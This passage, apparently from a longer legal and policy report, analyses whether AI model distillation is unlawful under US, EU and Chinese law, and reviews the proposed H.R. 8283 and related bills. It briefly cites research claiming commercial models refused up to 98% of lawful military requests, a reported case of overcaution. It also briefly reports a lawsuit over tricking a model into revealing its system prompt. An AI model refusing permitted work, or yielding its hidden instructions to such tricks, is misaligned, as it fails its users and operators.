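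The essay also raises the best objection to its own position, which is that Congress deliberately protected reverse engineering and a company shouldn't be able to cancel that protection through its terms of service. It concedes that if a customer got access honestly and broke only the training ban, a court might leave the provider with only a contract claim.

Sokhansanj has a different objection. He accepts that coordinated accounts give providers their best trade secret argument, but thinks it fails because the distiller still receives the kind of answer a legitimate user could get. This seems right for ordinary answers. Fake accounts can show that the distiller used improper means, but the provider still has to show that the distiller took something secret.

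OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, raised similar questions in three lawsuits in 2025. It accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of using a doctor's stolen credentials to access its system and then tricking the model into revealing its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) quoted legal scholars who were sceptical of the trade secret claim. James Grimmelmann of Cornell University called getting models to reveal such prompts a "competitive sport", and Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University said that banning reverse engineering doesn't turn something easy to discover into a secret. The alleged use of stolen credentials gave OpenEvidence a better argument that Pathway had obtained the prompt by improper means.

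No court gave a final answer. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and later with Doximity (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). Sokhansanj mentions a settled suit over jailbreaking without naming it. He probably means the Veracity case, the only one of the three that had settled when he wrote, although the published doubts he mentions fit the Pathway case better.

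If a provider could prove that it had a trade secret, its claim would have some advantages over a contract claim. Acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability, so the provider wouldn't have to prove that the laboratory trained on it. It would need that proof to claim profits from the student model, and Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that proving use will be one of the hardest parts of such cases. Trade secret law can also apply to conduct abroad. In 2024, the Seventh Circuit let Motorola recover profits from foreign sales by the Chinese company Hytera, which had used American trade shows to promote radios containing Motorola's stolen code.

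People who build on a distilled model could also be liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. A start-up that downloaded Qwen before any public accusation could plausibly say it had no reason to know. That would be harder to say after Anthropic accused Alibaba by name, although an unproven accusation from a competitor may not count as reason to know.

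### When does access become hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids people from obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a victim can sue if its losses reach $5,000 in a year.

Breaking a website's terms generally isn't enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act under the Supreme Court's ruling in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, since he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A laboratory that opens an account honestly and then trains on the answers had authorised access, and the rule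 it broke was about what it could do afterwards.

A provider can withdraw authorisation to access its service, as Facebook did in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks at once, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking the terms alone didn't violate the CFAA, but that Power had no authorisation once it received the letter. The same court still relied on the case in a 2022 ruling on LinkedIn, where it distinguished Facebook's password-protected pages from public profiles that anyone could read.

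Liability is clearest when credentials are stolen. In United States v. Cuomo, as Sokhansanj describes it, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records. The site was public, but the records were behind an authentication check. A reseller that uses a company's stolen API key does much the same. A laboratory that buys access from the reseller could also be liable if it knew the key was stolen, but the provider would have to prove that knowledge.

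The law is less certain about whether opening a first account under a false name violates the CFAA. A laboratory in China that lies about its location gains access it would otherwise be denied, but the Supreme Court left open whether a written rule is enough to restrict access or a technical barrier is required. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a court in Washington, D.C., found that researchers wouldn't violate the CFAA by creating fake accounts on job websites. An AI provider that checks phone numbers or payment cards has a better argument than one that only lists supported countries in its terms.

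Returning under a new name after a ban looks more like Power's conduct. The provider would have to prove that the same laboratory was behind both accounts and knew about the ban. If a reseller opened the accounts, the laboratory may never have received notice of the ban. A provider could easily address this by sending the laboratory a letter, as Facebook did, withdrawing permission to use the provider's models directly or through anyone else. The laboratory would then find it much harder to claim that it thought it had permission.

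A successful lawsuit might still recover little. The CFAA mainly counts the costs of investigating and repairing the intrusion, not the revenue lost when customers switch to the student model. If engineers spend 300 hours tracing accounts at $150 an hour, the loss is $45,000, which is enough to sue but tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model. Facebook was awarded less than $80,000 against Power.

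Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win work, even though he hadn't intended to cause the client a financial loss. A laboratory that paid full price under a false name might face a similar charge, if a court accepted the model's answers as property. Private companies could also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim that covers interference with someone's equipment. Hulse and colleagues note that it typically requires some harm to the system's performance, which a provider may be unable to show.

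### Is it theft?

Calling distillation theft affects which laws people think should apply. Just Security writes of protecting US firms from "industrial-scale theft", and Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* also describes large-scale unauthorised distillation as model theft. On this view, Chinese laboratories benefit from American research without paying for it.

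Sokhansanj argues against calling distillation theft, because doing so would encourage Congress and the courts to give AI companies property rights in text they didn't write. Those companies trained their own models on other people's work, and such rights would let them keep doing so while preventing others from learning from their models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects even to the phrase "distillation attacks", because it associates an ordinary technique with hacking and jailbreaking.

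The two sides differ less on what the law should punish. Maldonado doubts that the CFAA and trade secret law are enough, but she wants Congress to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, not mere breaches of a company's terms. Sokhansanj also wants the authorities to focus on fraudulent access.

"Theft" is the right word for stealing API keys and payment cards. It fits copying a model's answers less well, since the provider still has its model and may have been paid in full. Copying can count as theft of a trade secret, but only if there is a secret and the copier used improper means. Reverse engineering by itself is not improper. *Reverse Engineering* quotes Judge Richard Posner's provocative remark that it is "perfectly lawful to 'steal' a firm's trade secret by reverse engineering". "Fraud" is a more accurate word for what the Chinese laboratories allegedly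 did to get access.

### The European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) is slightly more favourable to a provider's claim than US law. Besides unauthorised access, it covers any acquisition "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could easily include using thousands of fake accounts. It also lets courts order products withdrawn from the market if they "significantly" benefit from an unlawfully acquired secret. If a student model qualified as such a product, a court could stop its developer from selling it in Europe.

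Reverse engineering is lawful under the directive too. A person may study a product that is available to the public, or one in their lawful possession if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* reads this as letting a contract remove that freedom, but the wording is less clear. The duty condition seems to apply only to products in someone's possession, and a distiller would argue that ChatGPT is available to the public. A provider could reply that only ChatGPT's answers are public, and could cite the directive's preamble, which allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering, but the provider would still have to identify a secret.

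The EU also has a database right with no close equivalent in the United States. It protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. It can cover repeated extraction of small parts, which might include a distiller collecting answers one by one, but such a claim would face three obstacles.

The EU's database right covers only collections of independent items that people can access individually, and a model's weights aren't like that. The EU's Court of Justice also held in British Horseracing Board v. William Hill (2004) that the right protects money spent gathering or checking existing data, not money spent creating it, so what an AI company spends generating its model's answers doesn't count. The right belongs to makers based in the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't qualify through their US companies. France's Mistral could meet that condition but would face the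 other two problems.

The same essay suggests that a provider could use EU rules on text and data mining, which let copyright owners opt out of having their works used for training. But opting out only removes an exception to existing rights. If nobody has copyright or a database right in Claude's answers, a distiller doesn't need the exception.

EU competition law could help the distiller instead. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and a rival might argue that a ban on training with a model's outputs is such an abuse. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that refusing an app access to a platform built for outside developers can be abusive even if the app could survive without it. The rival might compare that platform to an API, which is also built for outside developers.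 But the rival would first have to show that the provider is dominant, which is difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other. A provider could also defend a ban on safety grounds.

National law may give providers more protection. Germany's Act against Unfair Competition bars a business from selling an imitation of a competitor's product if the business dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make the imitation. Using fake accounts to collect a model's outputs fits that description well. But the provider would also have to persuade a court that a student model with its own weights and design is an imitation rather than a rival product that does the same job.

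### China

On paper, Chinese law addresses the alleged conduct more directly than US law does. The amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on 15 October 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining or using data that another business lawfully holds through fraud, coercion or the evasion of technical controls, if this harms that business and disrupts market competition. The data doesn't have to be secret or copyrighted.

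Opening thousands of accounts with false identities looks like fraud, and returning after a ban looks like evading a control. A defendant could argue that an answer isn't data the provider "holds", because it doesn't exist until someone asks for it. OpenAI and Anthropic would also struggle to show harm in the Chinese market, where they don't sell. The law would be more useful to a Chinese developer if a competitor distilled its closed model. It can also cover conduct abroad that harms businesses in China.

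Chinese courts were already protecting data and models before the amendment. In a 2016 case, the social network Weibo sued Maimai, a professional networking app, for taking more user data through Weibo's API than their agreement allowed. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court treated this as unfair competition as well as a contractual matter. A distiller that misuses an API is in a similar position, although Weibo's users had supplied the data and the court was also concerned about their consent.

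The same court went further in March 2025, in a dispute over a filter that turns pictures into comic-style drawings. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model for the filter, and the maker of a rival camera app used a model with essentially the same structure and parameters. The court held that Douyin's investment in the model gave it a competitive interest worth protecting, and that taking the structure and parameters was unfair competition.

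That ruling protects the model itself, which US copyright law may not do. But a distiller trains new parameters, so the side-by-side comparison that helped Douyin wouldn't work. A provider could rely on the court's broader reasoning about unfairly exploiting a competitor's investment, though a judge could reasonably limit the case to direct copying.

Chinese trade secret law has much the same tension as American law. Rules issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2020 allow reverse engineering of products obtained through public channels, but a defendant who first acquired the secret improperly can't use that defence. Copyright helps a provider even less. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright in an AI-generated picture to the user who chose the prompts and settings, not to the model's developer. If a court applied that reasoning to a distiller's carefully written prompts, the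 distiller might own the resulting training data.

### The claims compared

A provider would bring every claim in the table except the one under EU competition law, which belongs to the distiller.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | It owns protected expression that the distiller copied | No human wrote the answers |
| US patent | The distiller infringed a valid patent | The teacher runs on the provider's servers, and the training may happen abroad |
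| US trade secret | The distiller used improper means to take a secret that the provider had reasonably protected | Ordinary customers can get the same answers |
| US CFAA | Access without authorisation and a loss of at least $5,000 | Linking new accounts to a laboratory that knew it was banned |
| EU trade secret | A secret and unlawful or dishonest acquisition | Identifying the secret |
| EU database right | A substantial investment in gathering, checking or presenting data | US companies don't qualify, and creating data doesn't count |
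| EU competition law | The provider is dominant and its ban is abusive | The leading providers compete with each other |
| German unfair competition | The student is an imitation based on dishonestly obtained knowledge | The student has its own weights and design |
| Chinese data rule | Fraud or evasion of controls to get data, with harm to the provider and the market | OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China |
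| Chinese protection of models | Unfair use of the model's structure and parameters | A distiller trains new parameters |

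## What have lawmakers and officials proposed?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law against distillation. The most detailed proposal is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It would require the government to publicly name foreign companies that distil American models without permission and to consider restricting exports to them. It would also let the President freeze their property in the United States. The White House has promised to help American companies defend their models, and other lawmakers want voluntary standards.

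### What would count as an attack?

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Possible targets included DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*.

The bill calls unauthorised distillation a "model extraction attack". It defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The queries must also meet at least one of three conditions:

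- They get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- They use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- They break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop or train another model.

The bill joins these three conditions with "or", so breaking the terms is enough to count as a "model extraction attack". A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts meets all three. A professor in Toronto who trains a small model on Claude's answers, using one paid account in her own name, meets only the last. The bill would still treat her work as an attack, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any model on those answers without its permission.

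Under this definition, a company can change what the government may punish by editing its terms. If Anthropic limited its ban to competing models, the professor's project might no longer count as an attack. OpenAI already limits its ban that way, so the same project might be lawful with GPT as the teacher model.

The bill's exclusion also depends on the owner, since training is not an attack if it complies with the terms or the owner has otherwise permitted it. This protects a foreign company that distils Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but it doesn't protect training just because it is done for research. The bill opens by calling authorised training a legitimate research method, but that passage only states Congress's opinion and gives researchers no rights.

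Some offences, such as trespass, already depend on the owner's permission. But in Van Buren, the Supreme Court declined to treat every misuse of permitted access as hacking, partly because criminal liability would then depend on private rules. H.R. 8283 wouldn't make the professor a criminal, but it would allow sanctions for breaching private terms.

Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She points out that companies' terms differ, change often and forbid plenty of conduct that poses little security risk. The table applies the bill's definition and hers to some examples, assuming the rest of the bill stays the same.

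| Conduct | H.R. 8283 as introduced | Maldonado's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing laboratory trains on Claude's answers through 20,000 false accounts | Covered | Covered |
| A Toronto professor trains a small model on Claude's answers through her own account | Covered | Not covered |
| A Beijing laboratory buys saved Claude conversations from a data vendor | Unclear, because the laboratory sent no queries | Probably not covered |
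| An American company trains a rival chatbot on GPT's answers | Not covered, because the company isn't foreign | Not covered |
| A Beijing laboratory distils the open-weight model R1 | Not covered | Not covered |

Maldonado's version fits the worst alleged conduct much better. It would probably miss purchased transcripts, but the introduced bill may miss them too.

### Inferring the purpose

Under the bill, an attack must be intended to build or improve another model. Providers can rarely see that purpose in their logs, so the bill lets officials infer it from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, a focus on particular capabilities, coordinated accounts and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs when it accused MiniMax.

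Without such a rule, the government could rarely prove an attack by a laboratory that kept its training data secret. But innocent work can produce the same signs. For example, when DeepSeek tested American models for its Nature paper, it sent them many highly structured queries around the time of its own releases.

The bill permits the inference but doesn't require it, so officials could accept an innocent explanation. It doesn't say how sure they must be.

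### Which companies does the bill cover?

H.R. 8283 would protect only closed models with American owners, and only against foreign parties. It would not cover xAI, which Musk said had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, because xAI is American. It would also not cover a Chinese laboratory that distilled a closed model from France's Mistral.

Under the bill, the foreign parties covered are "entities of concern". These include anyone based in China or Russia or controlled from there, and the Secretary of State could add certain other countries under US arms embargoes. The definition also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they are. It therefore covers the Toronto professor and could cover a company in France or Japan, although the bill's title mentions only "foreign adversaries".

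The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to help people get around a provider's location limits. The buyer doesn't have to be training a model, so a reseller that sells Claude access to a translator in Shanghai fits the definition. The bill exempts services that help people in these countries use the internet for free expression, which seems meant for VPNs.

An independent reseller in Singapore is a harder case. The government's first assessment covers account sellers only if they are entities of concern, and this reseller may not be one. Later reviews cover any foreign account seller that facilitates an attack, so the government could still consider the reseller for the Entity List. The bill's blocking sanctions apply only to entities of concern, so they might not apply to the reseller.

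### What would the government have to do?

| Time after the bill becomes law | Task |
|---|---|
| Within 180 days | The State Department assesses who has distilled American models and who supplied the accounts |
| Within 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress and publishes advice on detecting and preventing distillation |
| Within 210 days | Officials from several departments vote on adding companies to the Entity List |
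| Every year for three years | Commerce updates its report |
| No deadline | State publishes a list of attackers, and the President decides whether to impose sanctions |

The assessment must estimate how many attacks took place in the previous two calendar years, how much damage the successful ones did and whether foreign governments helped. It must also compare ways of detecting attacks. Just Security expects the assessment to show how central distillation is to specific Chinese laboratories, and considers this especially important because public evidence doesn't yet show it. Officials with access to intelligence and the companies' records might be able to find out.

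The State Department would then have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and companies that had carried out or directed attacks "in the past year". DeepSeek's original R1 came out in January 2025, so the accusation about that model would probably be too old to qualify. Alibaba's alleged campaign of May to July 2026 might be recent enough, depending on when the bill became law. A name could stay on the public list for up to five years.

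The bill's Entity List provision would require officials to vote only on companies that carried out or facilitated attacks after the State Department finished its assessment. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, State would have until 30 June to finish, and the vote would be due by 30 July. If State took all that time, the vote would cover only about a month of distillation. This limit may be a drafting mistake, or a deliberate way to give companies a chance to stop. Commerce can already put companies on the Entity List without the bill, so it could list Alibaba even if the required vote didn't cover it.

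An affiliate counts if listed companies together own at least 50% of it. This threshold covers a joint venture in which a listed company holds exactly half, but the one in Anthropic's ownership rule does not.

The bill would also let the President impose blocking sanctions, including for past attacks, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. The sanctions would freeze the company's property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it, with exceptions such as food, medicine and humanitarian aid. An American who knowingly broke the sanctions could go to prison. The bill doesn't make distillation itself a crime, so the laboratory's engineers couldn't be imprisoned merely for distilling.

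### The version the committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after adopting an amendment from Huizenga by voice vote. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) doesn't describe the amendment. But in June Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill, and his text in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) probably reflects the committee's changes.

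The June text moves the assessment and the public list from State to Commerce. The original divided the work awkwardly, with State carrying out the assessment and Commerce consulting the companies and reporting the results. Commerce also runs the Entity List, so putting it in charge makes sense. The President could still impose sanctions, but the text no longer says he would act through the Secretary of State.

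Both versions define an attack the same way, including the "or", the inference of purpose and the exclusion. Maldonado also made her criticism after the committee's vote. So although the unanimous vote shows that both parties wanted to act against distillation, it doesn't seem to have settled the bill's main problem.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, the day after the committee's vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security quotes its four main commitments. The administration would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate with each other, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

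The commitments Just Security quotes have no deadlines, penalties or named targets. The promise to explore measures is especially weak, since the government could keep it without taking any action. The government has done more to share information. The State Department reportedly told US diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory in September.

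Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked in July about punishing Chinese companies, but by mid-October the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

### Would sanctions change anything?

Just Security argues that technical defences can't stop distillation as long as Chinese laboratories gain a lot from it and risk little. It recommends putting the laboratories on the Entity List first, then imposing sanctions under IEEPA if they continue. It also supports the bill's use of "may" rather than "must" for sanctions, because the President could offer not to impose them if a company stopped distilling.

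FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents it as part of US chip policy. The group regards distillation as a loophole in the export controls, because a laboratory that can't buy enough advanced chips to develop a strong model can distil an American one instead. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that keeping American technology from foreign rivals would give US companies more time to develop their models safely. Both arguments depend on how much distillation helps foreign laboratories.

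The Entity List may not deter companies from distilling. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, yet Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude on a large scale in mid-2026. This isn't a fair test, because the government listed Zhipu over its alleged help to the Chinese military, and stopping distillation wouldn't have got it off the list. But if the accusation is true, a company can keep distilling while on the list. The list restricts what others may supply to a company, which matters less once the company has the chips it needs.

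The Entity List is also a poor bargaining tool in one respect. Under existing rules, officials can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove it, so a laboratory might doubt that good behaviour would get it off the list.

Blocking sanctions are a stronger threat, at least against a company with a large international business. A laboratory with no property or customers abroad has much less to lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so sanctions could hurt it badly, but they could also hurt American shareholders and customers, which might make a president reluctant to use them.

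### Voluntary standards from NIST

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a smaller bill focused on defence, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by foreign entities. Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, and George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, sponsored the bill. Johnson (2026) described it on 22 October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

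The bill covers entities based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, those acting under the direction of companies there, and any others NIST's director designates. A Toronto professor would normally fall outside it. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Technical experts would therefore decide a question that H.R. 8283 largely leaves to companies' terms. Their definition would carry no penalties, but Congress could later use it in a law that imposes them.

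Harrigan told Johnson that American companies are six to 12 months ahead and that rivals can follow them for "5 to 10%" of the cost. Johnson gives no source for the percentage. Harrigan fears that China will save its money until the American market falters, then invest heavily and overtake. Whitesides emphasized safety more and said that each month of delay for China gives the United States another month to build safeguards.

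Maldonado also wants NIST to develop standards for detection, for limiting abusive API use and for working out who is responsible. These standards could help smaller AI companies that don't have Anthropic's investigators. The standards would probably help less with the hardest problem, which is recognising related accounts when the distiller has tried to disguise the connection.

### The November report from the House

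Two House committees published a report on 20 November after spending seven months studying why American companies use Chinese AI models. They used documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China announced the results in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The other committee was the House Homeland Security Committee. The two committees conclude that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Because they consulted American AI developers, received classified briefings and drew on the agencies' September advisory, their conclusion is only partly independent of the earlier accusations.

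The committees also find that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. H.R. 8283 could do little about this, because it covers only foreign account sellers and foreign distillers. If a Chinese laboratory bought data from an American vendor, the bill would not cover the vendor.

Besides distillation, the committees fear that companies will come to depend on Chinese models. They compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone networks bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees fear that the models will be harder to trace than the equipment because anyone can download, rename and adapt them.

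Their recommendations come under five headings: building American alternatives, finding out which models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The section on penalties takes up about a page, compared with about five on sharing information and strengthening defences.

### An antitrust safe harbour

American AI companies say antitrust law makes them cautious about exchanging evidence of attacks. H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel for them to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't protect them when they share information with each other. Just Security suggests adding that protection either to this bill or to a renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

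The 2015 law was due to expire in December 2026. The House's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Extending it unchanged may not solve the problem, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Companies could probably rely on the law to share details of stolen keys, but it is less clear that they could use it to share details of a customer who opened an account honestly and broke only the training ban.

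A new safe harbour could also be too broad if it let companies agree on which customers to refuse, since some of those customers would be their competitors. Just Security proposes protecting coordination on a specified list of AI security risks. Congress could reduce the danger by protecting the exchange of evidence while letting each company decide for itself whom to ban.

### What is already law?

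Congress often attaches other measures to the annual defence bill because it nearly always passes. In June, FDD Action urged lawmakers to include H.R. 8283 and several bills on chips. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its version of the bill. It is unclear whether that version included Huizenga's text.

The Senate seemed more interested in chips than in distillation. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the main package of Senate amendments was going to include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The MATCH Act would bring allies' controls on chip-making tools into line with American ones, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where advanced chips are. None of the three bills deals mainly with distillation.

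By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still negotiating the final bill in early December. H.R. 8283 could become law as part of that bill or on its own. If neither happens before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same is true of the NIST bill.

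The FY2026 defence act, which is already law, restricts what AI the Pentagon can buy. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon can make exceptions for research and some national security work. The ban applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, but it doesn't regulate distillation either.

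### Could the government name the wrong company?

Maldonado worries that the public list would rest on AI companies' accusations without independent verification. A wrongly named company could lose customers and investors even if no sanctions followed. H.R. 8283 doesn't require the government to publish its reasons, and it forbids the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without that provider's permission. It also contains no procedure for challenging a listing.

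Just Security argues that the bill would be an improvement because the government now builds its cases for sanctions and Entity List decisions largely in secret. Regular reports to Congress would at least make officials apply a consistent method, but a report can satisfy Congress without giving the accused company enough detail to answer it. The agencies' September advisory shows why that detail matters, since its entry on DeepSeek named models released too late to have been used to train R1. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each company named and keeping only sensitive sources and methods secret. This would place little burden on the government and might have caught the advisory's mistakes.

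### Research, open models and cloud companies

Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. The bill's defenders can reply that it covers only closed models, allows authorised training and leaves American researchers alone. Officials would be unlikely to pursue one professor in Toronto, but she can't know that when she plans her project, and the bill would require the State Department to list her if the assessment identified her. A short exemption for non-commercial research through accounts opened under real identities would remove that risk without helping a laboratory that uses fake accounts.

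Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because thousands of American companies can download Qwen or Kimi for free. If the President imposed blocking sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot, those companies would need to know whether they could keep using a model they had already downloaded and whether they could accept an update. Just Security acknowledges that this would be a hard question. The companies might argue that published weights are protected because IEEPA generally doesn't let the President block the exchange of information, but courts would have to decide whether weights count as information.

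Cloud companies might also have to check whether a customer was on the Entity List or belonged to a listed company, and sanctions could affect payments and hosting contracts. Just Security considers these concerns legitimate but manageable if the government licenses harmless dealings and gives companies time to end the others. Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions, so the burden would probably fall hardest on small businesses that route requests to other companies' models.

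### Would the leading companies become stronger?

Critics of the training bans, including Henderson and Lemley, argue that the bans protect established AI companies from competition. H.R. 8283 would add the threat of government action, but only against foreign rivals. An American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms would still, at most, lose its account or face a contract claim, while a French one might also be put on a public list of attackers.

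Sanctions on open-weight models could have a larger effect on competition. The two House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If sanctions made Chinese models unusable before such an alternative existed, many customers would have to pay OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead. The committees propose building an American alternative, but that will take time. Until then, sanctions would protect these companies from cheap competition, including from models that relied little on distillation.

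### Is it fair?

Johnson notes that many writers, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. These companies now want the government to stop others from training on their models' answers. Critics think the companies are asking for a protection that they have denied to everyone else.

H.R. 8283 would give AI companies' terms of service a force that other websites' terms don't have. If a foreign company breached Anthropic's terms by training on Claude's answers, the US government would investigate and might impose sanctions, whereas Reddit has to go to court itself to enforce its user agreement against Anthropic. Supporters of the bill can answer that Chinese laboratories allegedly lied about who they were and used stolen cards, while a company that reads a public web page deceives nobody. This is a good answer for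 the bill's conditions about fraud and evading controls, but not for its condition about terms of service.

Maldonado thinks the government itself faces pressure to train around models' restrictions. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military requests. She distinguishes training on lawfully acquired models from fraudulent extraction, and wants Congress to spell out the difference.

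Her narrower definition would also answer much of the fairness objection. A law against large-scale account fraud could apply the same standard to an AI company that used false identities to collect a newspaper's articles. Such a law wouldn't require AI companies to own their models' answers or Congress to decide whether learning from someone else's work is wrong.

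## How much does distillation add to a rival's model?

The case for sanctions assumes that Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distilling American models. In experiments, distillation has greatly improved particular skills, especially mathematics, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. It adds much less to what a model knows, and it works best when the model being trained is already strong. Nobody has publicly measured how much it added to any of the accused companies' commercial models.

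### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

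Paid raters who didn't know which model had written which answer judged about 70% of the imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitation did much worse than ChatGPT on tests of knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more conversations didn't help with programming or problem-solving either.

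The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a student model did the same 81% of the time, up from 13% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the student gave a neat, confident list like ChatGPT's, but everything in it was wrong.

Copying one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in the test. Training on these raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%, almost two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's score. Starting from a larger model also helped more than adding conversations. The researchers concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, and that copying ChatGPT's full range of abilities would take a dataset much closer in size to a pre-training corpus.

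### What reasoning traces changed

Later experiments overturned the finding that imitation does little for problem-solving. They used much stronger student models and trained them on teacher models' text that showed how to work through a problem.

In the best-known comparison, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek started with two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They improved one by reinforcement learning on its own attempts and fine-tuned the other on examples produced with R1. They tested both on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

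| Training | Amount | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reinforcement learning | Over 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 804,745 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

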